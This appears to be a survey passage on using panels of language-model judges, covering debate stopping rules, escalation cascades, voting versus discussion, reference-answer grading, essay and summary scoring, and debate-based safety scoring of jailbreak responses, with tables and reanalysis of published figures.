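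*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* has a model rate the agreement after each round from 0 to 1. Labelled debates show how likely each rating is when the participants have usefully converged and when they have not. The stopping rule adds up the log likelihood ratios and ends the debate when the total rises above 2.94 or falls below −2.94, limits that correspond to a 5 per cent risk of each kind of error. In one example calibration, a rating of 0.85 adds 4.71 and ends the debate at once, while a rating near 0.55 adds almost nothing.

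The participants were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On school mathematics, the rule stopped debates after 1.01 rounds on average and used about 4 model calls per question instead of 15. Accuracy was 97.0 per cent, compared with 99.0 per cent for five full rounds. On the MMLU exam questions, the agreement ratings did not differ between right and wrong answers, so 99.5 per cent of debates ran to the limit of eight rounds. The rule cost 2.1 times as much as five fixed rounds there, with nearly the same accuracy (94.2 and 93.8 per cent). A developer can find this problem in the labelled debates before paying for the rest.

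Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, applied early stopping to judging. In D3, advocates argue for each of two chatbot replies, a judge scores the arguments, and five jurors with different personas read the transcript and vote separately. All roles run on GPT-4-Turbo. One version, MORE, gives each reply three advocates and runs a single round. The other, SAMRE, gives each reply one advocate and runs up to five rounds, stopping early if the scores settle or the budget runs out.

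| Method, MT-Bench | Agreement with humans (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.5 | 850 |
| ChatEval | 78.2 | 2,800 |
| D3, one round (MORE) | 85.1 | 3,050 |
| D3, several rounds (SAMRE) | 86.3 | 4,650 |

Of 1,200 evaluations with the multi-round version, 58 per cent stopped by round 2, and the overall average was 2.71 rounds. Early stopping used 40 per cent fewer tokens than five fixed rounds, and continuing would have changed only 6 per cent of the verdicts.

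Harrasse and colleagues report that the multi-round version uses 4.65 times as many tokens as a single judge, but the totals in their table, 4,650 and 850, give a ratio of about 5.5. The totals also look too low. Five jurors who each read the question and both replies would use close to 4,000 tokens before reading any arguments, so the counts probably leave out some of the input.

It is also unclear whether the debate produced the gain. A single juror without a persona scored 72.5 per cent, the same as the single judge. Using five jurors raised this to 81.3 per cent, and giving them personas raised it to 85.1. Those two steps account for the whole improvement of the one-round version, so none of it is left to attribute to the advocates. Five jurors voting without any debate would have been a useful comparison.

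### Escalating to a stronger judge or a person

A single judge's confidence can also determine which items are passed on. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) starts with a cheap judge that compares two texts. If its confidence is too low, a stronger judge takes over. If the strongest judge's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict and the item can go to a person.

Models are bad at stating their confidence, so the team measured it indirectly. They simulated up to five annotators by prompting the judge with examples of a different person's preferences each time, then averaged the probabilities it gave to each text. Confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree. For GPT-4-Turbo on one set of chatbot replies, this reduced the average gap between confidence and actual agreement with people from about 22 points to 10.

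The method sets the confidence threshold using several hundred human-labelled items. It starts with a very high threshold and lowers it in steps, computing at each step an upper bound on the rate of disagreement with people. It stops before the bound exceeds the developer's limit. If the target is 85 per cent agreement, at least 90 per cent of thresholds chosen this way should meet it, provided the new items resemble the labelled ones.

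On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4-Turbo alone agreed with people on about 78 per cent of items. A cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo met a target of 85 per cent agreement in 91 per cent of runs, and needed GPT-4-Turbo for only 17.5 per cent of its verdicts. But it gave verdicts on only 63.2 per cent of items, and the rest would go to a person or go unjudged. People disagreed with one another more on the remaining items, which suggests that many had no clear answer.

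Costs depend on how many times the cascade prompts each judge. With one prompt per judge and a target of 80 per cent, it cost 21.5 per cent as much as GPT-4-Turbo and judged 77.6 per cent of items. With five prompts per judge and a target of 85 per cent, it cost 2.8 times as much as a single GPT-4-Turbo call, but less than five such calls.

Passing items through judges in a fixed order assumes that each judge is better than the last on every type of item. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, use labelled items to measure what each judge adds to a panel whose members don't communicate. A judge joins only if it reduces the panel's prediction error by a set amount, either on all items or on one recognisable type of item.

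| Task | Best single judge (%) | All judges (%) | Selected judges (%) | Average number of selected judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in mathematics solutions | 62.5 | 66.7 | 68.4 | 2.9 |
| LLMBar, instruction following | 68.2 | 66.9 | 73.3 | 3.5 |
| Arena100K, human preferences | 62.6 | 61.9 | 62.6 | 1.0 |
| MATH-500, answers to hard problems | 91.7 | 93.1 | 92.0 | 1.7 |

The mathematics-solutions panel included a checking program that used little compute, as well as language models. On Arena100K, the best plan was to call one judge and stop. The large gain on LLMBar depended on knowing whether an item came from the ordinary or the adversarial part of the benchmark, which is not known for real outputs. On LLMBar, a cascade that called the next judge when the previous one was unsure had a higher prediction error than the selected judges.

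### Errors that no disagreement reveals

If judges debate only when they disagree, they never revisit an error they all made. In the example with 1,000 items, 64 of the 800 unanimous verdicts are wrong, and even a perfect discussion of the split items would correct none of them. Real panels also make such errors. Kohli's nine judges were wrong on about 9 per cent of the MNLI items on which they agreed.

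Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi report that 66 per cent of the questions on which debate helped had a unanimous wrong vote. In their table for Llama, debate helped on 47 questions, and only 17 of them (36 per cent) had unanimous first answers. The 66 per cent also includes two-against-one splits. For Ministral, 5 of the 27 questions on which debate helped were unanimous. Debating every unanimous question would not have helped either model, since debate hurt on slightly more of these questions than it helped.

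They also asked Llama to give a reason why its unanimous answer might be wrong, and then to keep or change the answer. It changed all 127 answers, so the check could not separate the wrong ones from the right ones. The wording of the prompt may have pushed it towards changing.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found the same problem in a judging task. Three judges assessed factual claims and could return "conflicting" when the evidence pointed both ways. Of the 27 cases examined in which the panel wrongly chose a side, 14 were unanimous, so a gate that sends only disagreements to debate would have missed them. In the other 13, one judge had noticed the conflict but was outvoted. When one "conflicting" verdict was enough to decide the result, the panel caught 89.3 per cent of conflicting claims, up from 77.3, but its accuracy on clear claims fell from 78.0 to 67.0 per cent.

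Finding unanimous errors requires information from outside the panel. *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when judges without a reference text are likely to accept the same false claim, and sends their high-risk "accept" verdicts to a check against evidence. A random audit is simpler. If a person checks 100 of the 800 unanimous verdicts in the example, about 8 should be wrong. The developer could then estimate the error rate at 8 per cent, give or take about 5 points, and judge whether unanimity is a safe reason to skip further checks.

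## Judging answers that have a checkable correct result

When a task has a known correct answer, checking against it can reveal an error that every judge shares. How much voting or discussion among several judges can help depends on whether they see that answer.

### With and without a reference answer

A judge with a reference answer mostly has to compare two answers. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes its verdict as

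v = LLM(q, r, c)

where q is the question, r the reference answer and c the candidate answer. Suppose the question asks for 15 per cent of 240, the reference is 36 and a student writes "36.0". A judge can accept this without knowing how percentages work. Without the reference, it has to solve the problem or check the student's working.

Judging is much harder without a reference answer. Phi-4, an open model with 14 billion parameters, judged 92.1 per cent of answers to the MATH competition problems correctly when Laddha and colleagues supplied the reference. *JudgeBoard* (Bi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) withheld the reference and reports only 69.4 per cent for the same model on three MATH topics. The two studies used different students and questions, so the comparison is rough. JudgeBench, one of the datasets in Hu and colleagues' debate experiments, contains 350 pairs of responses labelled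 by objective correctness rather than taste. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that even GPT-4o often did only slightly better on it than random guessing.

A reference can also mislead judges because it may list only one of several right answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that the reference-based labels marked wrong but human annotators found factually correct. Judges who saw only the references gave these answers mean scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges who saw retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. More judges with the same incomplete reference would probably repeat the error.

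If there is no reference answer, a judge can answer the question itself and compare the student's answer with its own. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) warns that a judge confident in a wrong answer will reject correct answers, and recommends the method only for judges that answer accurately in the subject being tested.

### When a program can do the judging

Some outputs can be judged without a language model. A program can compare two numbers, or check that 1/2 and 0.5 are equal. A test suite can run submitted code, and a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a formal proof. Other judges' opinions don't affect the results of these tools, and having a panel discuss the results could only introduce errors.

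Each tool answers a narrower question than a developer may care about. A program that looks for the largest number in a list but starts from 0 will pass any test suite that contains only positive numbers, even though it fails on lists of only negative numbers. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement expresses the intended theorem. A judge is useful for these remaining questions.

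Answer-matching programs also fail when a right answer takes an unexpected form. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared math-verify, a widely used program, with language models that had the reference answer. Half of the 2,000 answers were right, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Grader | Numbers (%) | Expressions (%) | Multiple choice (%) | Text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
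| math-verify | 85.6 | 75.6 | 55.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.2 | 91.6 | 93.6 | 87.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 90.2 | 96.8 | 90.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.0 | 94.8 | 99.2 | 91.4 |

So a small model beat the program even on numbers. An exact match is still strong evidence that an answer is right, but a failed match may only mean that the wording differs. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) therefore grades answers to search questions with a program first, and uses GPT-5.6 Luna only when the program finds no exact match. For mathematics, the judge grades only problems whose reference answer is a description that no program can match.

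One judge with a reference answer may be enough for the remaining answers. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-32B matched human labels on 92.67 per cent of 300 answers, and only seven of the 197 answers it accepted were wrong. Its agreement with the stronger GPT-5.4 was similar, at 92.8 per cent.

Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 answers from cases where five good judges had split three to two. On these, gpt-oss-120b scored 87.9 per cent, which supports sending split items to a stronger judge. A majority vote of the five may have done well too, although the study doesn't report one. Such a split gives the judges an average of 60 per cent if the majority is right and 40 per cent if it is wrong. They averaged 60.6 per cent when they judged the set again. Some verdicts must have changed, since the average would otherwise be at most 60, but the original majority was probably right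 more often than not.

### Sixteen small judges with the reference supplied

Laddha and colleagues ran the largest test of voting and debate on checkable answers. Two models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, served as the students, and each answered 32,412 questions from eight benchmarks. Three benchmarks cover mathematics, two cover school science, and the other three test sentence completion, pronouns and common misconceptions. The judges had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters and saw the question, the reference answer and the student's answer. Each judge gave 64,824 verdicts in each setting.

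Phi-4 was the best single judge, scoring 89.55 per cent with one-word verdicts. The team then tested all ten possible three-judge votes among the five best judges. The best vote, by Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, scored 89.61 per cent, and the worst scored 88.82. The best vote beat Phi-4 alone by about 39 verdicts out of 64,824, and one of its three judges wrote long reasoning for every item.

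Laddha and colleagues conclude that the best judges share most of their mistakes, which fits the formula for effective votes. However, errors in the answer key may explain some of this overlap. The strongest judges reached almost the same maximum score on several benchmarks. On HellaSwag, the sentence-completion test, the best scores of six judges from two families all lay between 79.3 and 79.8 per cent, and on the easier science questions they lay between 87.7 and 88.1 per cent.

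A judge that has the reference only needs to check whether the student picked the same option, so it shouldn't need the common sense that the team says makes HellaSwag hard. If the program that extracted the students' answers often misread them, every competent judge would lose the same points, which would explain the near-identical scores. Most of the three best judges' mistakes (60 to 65 per cent) were accepting answers labelled wrong, which would also happen if the program had marked right answers wrong. HellaSwag accounts for about 61 per cent of Phi-4's errors, so faulty labels there could hide most of the benefit of voting.

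### What debate did to the small judges

In each debate, three judges followed the usual sequence of giving blind verdicts, discussing them and, if they still disagreed, taking a majority vote. In each round, every judge was prompted to look for errors in all three judgments, then defend its verdict, correct it or explain why it agreed with another judge.

In the table, "best member alone" is the accuracy of the group's strongest judge working alone with the same limit on reasoning.

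| Debating judges | Best member alone (%) | Debate (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Qwen3-4B | 87.81 | 87.04 | −0.77 |
| 3 Phi-4-mini | 87.61 | 86.92 | −0.69 |
| 3 Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79.91 | 78.01 | −1.90 |
| 3 Qwen3-0.6B | 76.37 | 75.59 | −0.78 |
| 3 Llama-3.2-1B | 65.53 | 62.96 | −2.57 |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B | 87.81 | 84.52 | −3.29 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.96 | 83.89 | −2.07 |

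Every debate scored lower than its best member. Phi-4-mini, working alone and writing one word, scored 88.22 per cent, higher than any of the debates. The two mixed groups beat their average member by about one point, but weak judges lowered their scores below their strongest member's.

The study doesn't report how the same three judges would have voted without discussion, so we can't tell whether discussion was worse than a vote. The copies of a single model also ran at different levels of randomness (temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.9) to make their verdicts vary, which may have somewhat reduced their accuracy before the discussion began.

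Laddha and colleagues' error analysis offers some support for their explanation that wrong verdicts spread because correct/incorrect verdicts give judges little to exchange. In 35 to 40 per cent of cases where the three copies of Qwen3-4B started out split, wrong peers swayed a judge that had been right. Laddha and colleagues describe a correct judge that begins to doubt itself when it faces two opposing arguments. But that judge would already have lost a vote by two to one, so changing its verdict doesn't make the panel's result any worse than a vote would have been. Discussion does worse than voting only when it breaks up a correct majority. Laddha and colleagues don't separate these two situations or report how often wrong judges changed to the right verdict.

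### One-word verdicts and longer reasoning

Thirteen of the 16 judges ran under both a ten-token limit and an 8,192-token limit that left room for reasoning. On mathematics, eight of the 13 did better with the ten-token limit. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on GSM-Plus, a set of altered school mathematics problems, fell from 96.0 per cent with the short limit to 85.5 per cent with the long one. When reasoning at length, it erred mainly on solutions with plausible steps and a wrong final answer. It followed the student's argument and accepted the conclusion, despite instructions to compare only the final answers.

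On the general benchmarks, eight of the 13 did better with reasoning. One of the largest gains was Qwen3-4B's rise from 71.4 to 94.6 per cent on WinoGrande, where the student has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Laddha and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the pronouns, but a judge with the reference doesn't need to resolve them. Reasoning may have helped with something simpler, such as working out which option a rambling answer finally chose.

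All the debating judges wrote long verdicts. When Qwen3-4B judged GSM-Plus answers alone, it scored 97.7 per cent with one-word verdicts and 91.6 per cent with reasoning, so its debates on those problems began with the weaker method.

Instructions about judging style could lower accuracy even more than discussion did. A prompt to be lenient lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 86.8 to 76.6 per cent because the model began accepting wrong answers with plausible reasoning. A strict prompt lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 87.6 to 75.7 per cent when the model reasoned at length, because it began rejecting correct answers. Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by only 0.08 points across six such prompts when it gave one-word verdicts. A developer who gives judges different personalities for variety should therefore check how each one affects accuracy.

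The study tests only one debate protocol, and all its judges are small. None of the debating judges had more than 4 billion parameters, so Phi-4 and the other strongest judges did not take part. Three more groups ran with a lower limit on reasoning because their discussions no longer fitted in the context window, and the best of these scored 85.99 per cent. The judges always had the reference answer, so they had less to discuss than if they had to check a solution themselves.

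### Judges who have to check the answer themselves

Bi and colleagues tested debate without reference answers. GPT-4o-mini answered competition problems, and judges decided whether each answer was right. For the debates, copies of one model received different profiles, such as a "logical thinker" or a "robust reasoner" who verifies every step. Each copy gave a verdict without seeing the others', then read their evaluations. The copies were instructed to change their own evaluations only if they found a mistake in them, and a majority vote decided the result.

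The next table combines the published figures for algebra, number theory, and counting and probability. These cover about 500 answers, nearly half of them wrong.

| Model | One judge (%) | Debate (%) | Wrong answers caught by one judge (%) | Wrong answers caught by debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 69.0 | 86.6 | 41 | 76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.2 | 84.4 | 24 | 68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.4 | 82.8 | 43 | 66 |
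| Gemma3-12B | 73.6 | 71.2 | 49 | 43 |
| Gemma3-4B | 71.0 | 71.8 | 46 | 49 |
| Phi-4 | 69.4 | 68.0 | 39 | 37 |

The Qwen models' gains are among the largest any study reports for judges that talk to each other. Debate brought Qwen3-14B roughly level with the best larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scored 85.2 per cent alone. They differ by seven answers, which could be chance. Phi-4 and the Gemma models gained almost nothing or got worse.

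The experiment again lacks a vote without discussion for comparison, but voting can hardly explain Qwen's improvement. A single Qwen3-14B judge caught 41 per cent of the wrong answers. If three copies each caught 41 per cent independently, their majority would catch only 37 per cent, because most of the copies would usually accept a wrong answer. Even if some errors were much easier to spot than others, a vote of three identical copies could catch at most about 46 per cent. The profiles gave the copies different instructions, but they left Qwen3-14B's ratings against other judges mostly unchanged or lower. Switching on its reasoning mode didn't help either, and the model still scored 69.0 per cent.

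The two remaining likely causes are that the copies learned from one another's arguments or that they benefited from looking at the solution again. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that small models often gained more from rereading their own work than from reading their peers'. Bi and colleagues did not test rereading alone, so the result shows that a panel of Qwen judges can improve after its first verdicts, but not whether the improvement requires discussion.

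Both this study and Laddha and colleagues' used correct/incorrect verdicts, so the form of the verdict can't fully explain why debate failed in one and succeeded for Qwen in the other. The missing reference answer is a plausible explanation. Judges who have to check a solution themselves can point to a particular faulty step, and they start with many more errors to correct. The results for Phi-4 and Gemma show that these conditions aren't enough for debate to help every model.

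Evidence from newer and stronger judges is limited. Discussion hardly changed the accuracy of Shu's panel, which judged programs without a reference, but the panel's first verdicts left little room for improvement. High agreement among strong judges also doesn't show that their verdicts are correct. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) used frontier models to judge conversational replies and found that they often agreed, partly because of shared model families. Accuracy estimates based on their consensus did not reliably match the official labels.

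### Decision rules and stronger models

A debate's result also depends on when it stops and how it turns the final positions into one answer. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026) compared several rules on the same debates. In this answering study, groups of three, five or seven models took turns answering a question for up to five rounds. The study used 100 questions from each of four datasets and repeated every debate five times.

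"Early majority" stops after any round in which more than half the participants agree, and "unanimous consensus" waits for all of them. Another rule picks the answer with the highest average stated confidence after all five rounds. The authors' own rule uses entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of participants who chose answer i. The debate stops when H falls below a threshold that rises with the number of participants, n:

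θ = H_max × (1 − e^(−0.14n))

H_max is the entropy when participants are spread evenly over every option, which is 2 for a question with four options. With three participants, θ is 0.69 and a two-to-one split has an entropy of 0.92, so they continue until they are unanimous. With seven, θ is 1.25, so a five-to-two split, which has an entropy of 0.86, is enough to stop.

For correct/incorrect verdicts, H_max is 1, so seven judges would need to agree at least six to one to end the debate, and three or five judges would need to be unanimous. An early majority rule would end every debate among an odd number of judges after the first round if all the verdicts were readable. The entropy rule saved tokens on most multiple-choice debates, but on yes/no questions it often used more tokens than the early majority rule.

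The next table shows how groups of five identical models did under the early majority rule. The first figure in each cell is for one model working alone.

| Model | MMLU, exam questions (%) | MMLU-Pro, harder exam questions (%) | StrategyQA, yes/no reasoning (%) | CUAD, yes/no contract questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 55.0 → 60.0 | 39.0 → 40.2 | 59.2 → 66.8 | 64.8 → 65.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.4 → 72.8 | 40.4 → 47.2 | 67.0 → 67.0 | 68.8 → 64.6 |
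| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6 → 76.2 | 51.4 → 53.4 | 71.6 → 70.2 | 72.8 → 69.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.8 → 90.8 | 82.8 → 83.2 | 77.0 → 77.2 | 83.4 → 79.8 |

The weaker models gained on the exam questions, whereas GPT-5-mini gained almost nothing and lost 3.6 points on contracts. On MMLU, a group of five copies of GPT-5-mini wrote about four times as many tokens as one copy for the same accuracy. The debates were repeated on the same questions, so each figure could still differ by several points on another set of 100. Participants also spoke in turn from the start, so the results can't be compared with an independent vote.

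In groups of GPT-5-mini models, changing the decision rule shifted accuracy by at most 2 points for any group size and dataset. The rule mattered more when GPT-5-mini judged debates between weaker models. The judge scored each argument from 0 to 40 on qualities such as evidence and logic, and the answer with the highest average score won if it led in both of the first two rounds. For five copies of Phi-4-mini on MMLU, this raised accuracy from 60.0 per cent under early majority to 68.4 per cent. But GPT-5-mini alone scored 90.8 per cent on the same questions and wrote 550 tokens per question, compared with 2,509 for the judged debate.

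## Judging open-ended quality, subjective scores and safety

Without an answer key, researchers can only compare a judge's scores with the scores people give, and people often disagree. Suppose two teachers mark two essays from 1 to 5. Both give the first essay a 3, but one gives the second a 2 and the other gives it a 4, so both essays average 3. If every judge on a panel gives the second essay a 3, the panel matches the teachers' average exactly, even though neither teacher gave it that score.

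### Agreement among judges when people are divided

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions that split people, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, first answered the questions themselves and could call them debatable. They then judged two short answers, one for each side, and a tie counted as neutral. On matters of taste, the share of neutral responses fell by 72 to 96 percentage points when the models compared the two answers directly, and by 22 to 58 points when they judged a three-round debate between advocates.

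Some of this drop is reasonable, because a judge can consider a question open and still find one answer better written. GPT-4o became extremely neutral when one-word positions replaced the written answers. But a developer might misread a judge's preference for one answer as a verdict on the question itself.

The choice of judge mattered much more than the choice of debaters. Claude 3.5 Haiku called a tie in 8 to 11 per cent of debates, whichever of the five models had argued, and Llama 3.1 8B called a tie in 62 to 65 per cent. Several copies of Haiku would therefore nearly always pick a winner in debates that copies of Llama would mostly call ties. Agreement among copies of either model would reflect that model's tendencies and show little about how people's opinions would divide.

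### ChatEval's gains and its baseline

The early evidence for debate panels comes largely from open-ended judging. Chan and colleagues tested ChatEval on 80 questions, each with one reply from ChatGPT and one from the smaller model Vicuna-13B. The table shows how often each method matched the majority of three human annotators.

| Referee model | One referee (%) | FairEval's method (%) | ChatEval (%) |
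|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 53.8 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4 | 61.3 | 62.5 | 63.8 |

ChatEval beat a single referee by five questions with ChatGPT and by two with GPT-4. Even if debate changed only five of ChatGPT's verdicts and improved all five, a result that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in 16.

ChatEval also used more compute than the single referee. Its two referees each spoke twice, so it produced four responses to the single referee's one, and its later prompts were longer. FairEval's method is a better comparison because it is a kind of independent ensemble. It samples several assessments from one model, with the replies in both orders, and averages the scores. ChatEval beat it by one question with each model.

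The second test used 360 conversational replies that people had rated on four qualities. With GPT-4, debate raised the average Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.658 to 0.684. The correlation for naturalness rose from 0.532 to 0.630, but the one for groundedness, which concerns the reply's use of facts, fell from 0.774 to 0.722. With ChatGPT, the average rose only from 0.544 to 0.552. Chan and colleagues emphasise that debate with GPT-4 beat G-Eval, an earlier method with one judge, by 0.096 on average, but their single GPT-4 referee had already beaten it by 0.070.

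Chan and colleagues' most influential conclusion was that distinct roles are essential to debate. When both ChatGPT referees had the same description, "Annotator", debating brought no real improvement over one referee. This test used the same 80 questions, where the total gain from debate had been only five questions. Later designers nevertheless gave judges contrasting personalities, and some of these roles have drawbacks of their own, as the experiments with authority titles in ChatEval showed.

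### Strict and lenient judges

Song and colleagues tested contrasting roles on far more material. Six models (GPT-4o-mini, three sizes of Gemma 3 and two of Qwen3.5) scored 600 Korean essays for content, organisation and expression, and 700 English news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The reference score was the average from two human raters for each essay and three for each summary.

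In each debate, one model played both judges. The strict prompt told it to assume that the text had flaws and to give high scores only when the evidence was clear. The lenient prompt told it to give at least a 3 unless something was obviously wrong. The team also tested each role alone, a debate between two neutral judges, and a strict-lenient debate in which the judges saw each other's reasons but not each other's scores.

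| Procedure | Essays: RMSE | Essays: Spearman | Summaries: RMSE | Summaries: Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| One lenient judge | 0.582 | 0.478 | 0.498 | 0.417 |
| One strict judge | 0.973 | 0.499 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Two neutral judges debate | 0.733 | 0.451 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Strict and lenient judges debate | 0.935 | 0.424 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
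| Strict and lenient debate, scores hidden | 1.040 | 0.399 | 0.994 | 0.368 |

A single neutral judge did better than every debate on both measures. The neutral debate came close, but the strict-lenient debate did much worse. On summaries, the neutral debate's RMSE was only 0.005 higher than the single judge's, which could easily be chance (p = 0.32). On essays, about three quarters of the neutral debate's extra error came from one model, Gemma-3-12B, whose RMSE rose from 0.643 to 1.035. Qwen3.5-27B improved on both tasks when it debated a neutral copy of itself, with RMSE falling from 0.938 to 0.864 on essays and from 0.799 to 0.734 on summaries.

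The lenient judge's RMSE was low partly because its generosity happened to match that of the human raters, who averaged 3.49 for essays and 4.29 for summaries. The lenient judge ranked the texts less accurately than the neutral judge did.

### What the strict and lenient judges lost by talking

Song and colleagues also ran each judge alone, so their scores can be compared with and without debate. On essays, the lenient judge alone averaged 0.086 points above the human raters and the strict judge 0.754 points below. The midpoint of the two is 0.334 below. After debate, the average was 0.589 below, about 80 per cent of the way from the lenient judge to the strict one. On summaries, the midpoint was 0.335 below the human raters and the score after debate was 0.454 below.

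Those figures describe average harshness, which is only one part of accuracy. But the RMSEs of the two roles also limit how badly a silent pair could have done, because averaging two judges' scores never produces an RMSE above the mean of their separate RMSEs. For essays, the limit is

(0.973 + 0.582) / 2 = 0.778

and for summaries it is 0.691. The debates had RMSEs of 0.935 and 0.813, so the judges would have been more accurate if they had never talked. The silent pair may have done considerably better than these limits, since one judge's high scores partly cancel the other's low ones. Whether it would have beaten one neutral judge is unknown.

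Debate also made the rankings worse. On essays, the strict and lenient judges had Spearman correlations of 0.499 and 0.478 alone, but 0.424 after they debated. A developer with some human marks can correct a harsh judge by adding a constant to its scores, but this cannot fix the ranking. GPT-4o-mini's correlation fell the most, from 0.516 as a single neutral judge to 0.315 in the debate, while those of the two Qwen models barely fell.

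Agreement between the judges did not indicate accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B's strict and lenient judges started one point apart on essays and were 0.09 points apart after one exchange, but their final RMSE was 1.077, compared with 0.640 for the same model judging alone. Gemma-3-4B's judges stayed about 0.6 points apart through every round, and their RMSE of 0.600 was nearly the same as the single judge's.

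Song and colleagues suspected that judges were anchoring on one another's scores. Hiding the scores made the results worse and left the judges further apart, so anchoring does not explain the drift. The wording of the prompts may have contributed. In the essay debates, the revision prompt told the lenient judge to lower any score it had given without evidence, but told the strict judge only that it "may" raise a score. The summary prompts treated the two judges more evenly, and those debates went less far past the midpoint. Low scores may also be easier to argue for, because a judge can quote a spelling mistake but has nothing to quote when there are none. The study tested neither explanation.

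Using two different models did not solve the problem. With Qwen3.5-9B as the strict judge and Gemma-3-27B as the lenient one, RMSE on essays was 1.143. Swapping the roles reduced it to 0.746, but Gemma-3-27B alone had an RMSE of 0.528. No mixed pair beat that model on either task. In these tests, a developer with human scores would therefore have gained more from finding the best single judge than from arranging a debate. Accuracy on checkable answers is a poor way to find that judge, since Laddha and colleagues found that models rank differently on checkable and open-ended judging.

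### Debating whether a response is safe

Debate did much better at judging safety. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get harmful help from a model that would normally refuse. To measure how often jailbreaks succeed, developers need a judge that can tell a harmful response from a refusal or harmless filler. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a test set of 11,100 responses from 11 target models and 12 kinds of prompt. People scored each response for risk from 1 to 10.

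The procedure first filters out obvious refusals, then selects five aspects of safety relevant to the case and removes meaningless text from the response. A critic argues that the response is unsafe, a defender replies, and a separate judge reads the exchange and gives the score. This is an advocate debate, so the judge has no earlier verdict of its own to defend. The discussion ends early if the two sides agree on the risk level or start repeating themselves.

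The next table shows the results with Qwen3-14B in every role. Kappa measures agreement with the human labels, and the costs use prices from mid-2025.

| Rounds of debate | Kappa | Cost of 10,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | $1.24 |
| 1 | 0.696 | $2.87 |
| 2 | 0.714 | $3.60 |
| 3 | 0.733 | $4.13 |
| 4 | 0.726 | $4.36 |
| 5 | 0.722 | $4.66 |

Three rounds of debate cost 3.3 times as much as none and raised kappa by 0.162. The first round produced about three quarters of that gain, which resembles Elasky and colleagues' finding that a single critique gave most of the benefit. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline after round 3 to accumulated errors, but the decline is too small to show that longer debates do harm. GPT-4o alone reached 0.759 for $9.03. The debate was slightly less accurate than this stronger single judge but cost less than half as much.

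The human labels may slightly favour GPT-4o. A second pair of annotators reviewed a response only when the first human score, GPT-4o's score and DeepSeek's score differed by more than 2 points. If the first annotator and both models made the same mistake, nobody checked the response again.

None of the versions was a plain independent vote. The obvious comparison would have been a majority vote over three separate runs of the no-debate version, which would have cost $3.72, a little less than three rounds of debate. The closest available comparison is JailJudge, an earlier system that combines several judging agents through voting and a further inference stage. With the same Qwen model, it reached a kappa of 0.555 for $4.30. The result favours debate, but JailJudge also uses different prompts and a different sequence of steps. It did no better than Lin and colleagues' judge without debate,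 which cost less than a third as much.

A vote of three copies could have reached 0.733 only by removing many errors, which is unlikely if the copies share most of their mistakes. The debate therefore probably added something beyond voting. The improvement could have come from the opposing arguments or simply from examining the response for longer, and testing a version with a critic but no defender would have helped to separate the two.

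The preparation steps contributed less than debate. Without debate, removing the refusal filter, the selected aspects and the text cleaning lowered kappa from 0.571 to 0.520. With three rounds of debate, removing only the selected aspects lowered it from 0.733 to 0.724. On a second set of safety judgments, the full procedure scored 0.684 and JailJudge 0.601, so the procedure also led outside the team's own data.

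### Roles, evidence and baselines

In Lin and colleagues' debate, the critic and defender look for evidence on opposite sides, and a separate judge applies the scoring standard. In Song and colleagues' strict-lenient debate, the roles change the standard itself, so the final score is the average from two judges who were each told to apply the wrong standard. Role differences can help when they lead judges to check different things, but judges who differ only in how generous they are have no new evidence to find.

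Scores on the safety rubric also depend on details the judge can find in the text. A score of 7 or 8 means that a response is clearly unsafe but lacks full practical detail, while 9 or 10 means that it gives direct and detailed help. A critic can point to the instructions, and a defender can show that a necessary step is missing. By contrast, two judges who disagree over whether an essay's organisation deserves a 3 or a 4 may have noticed exactly the same things in the essay.

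Scoring the summaries in Song and colleagues' study requires both kinds of judgment. Consistency depends on whether every claim in the summary appears in the article, while fluency is closer to a matter of taste. If debate is useful because of evidence, it should help more with consistency than with fluency. The published averages combine all four criteria, so they don't show whether it does.

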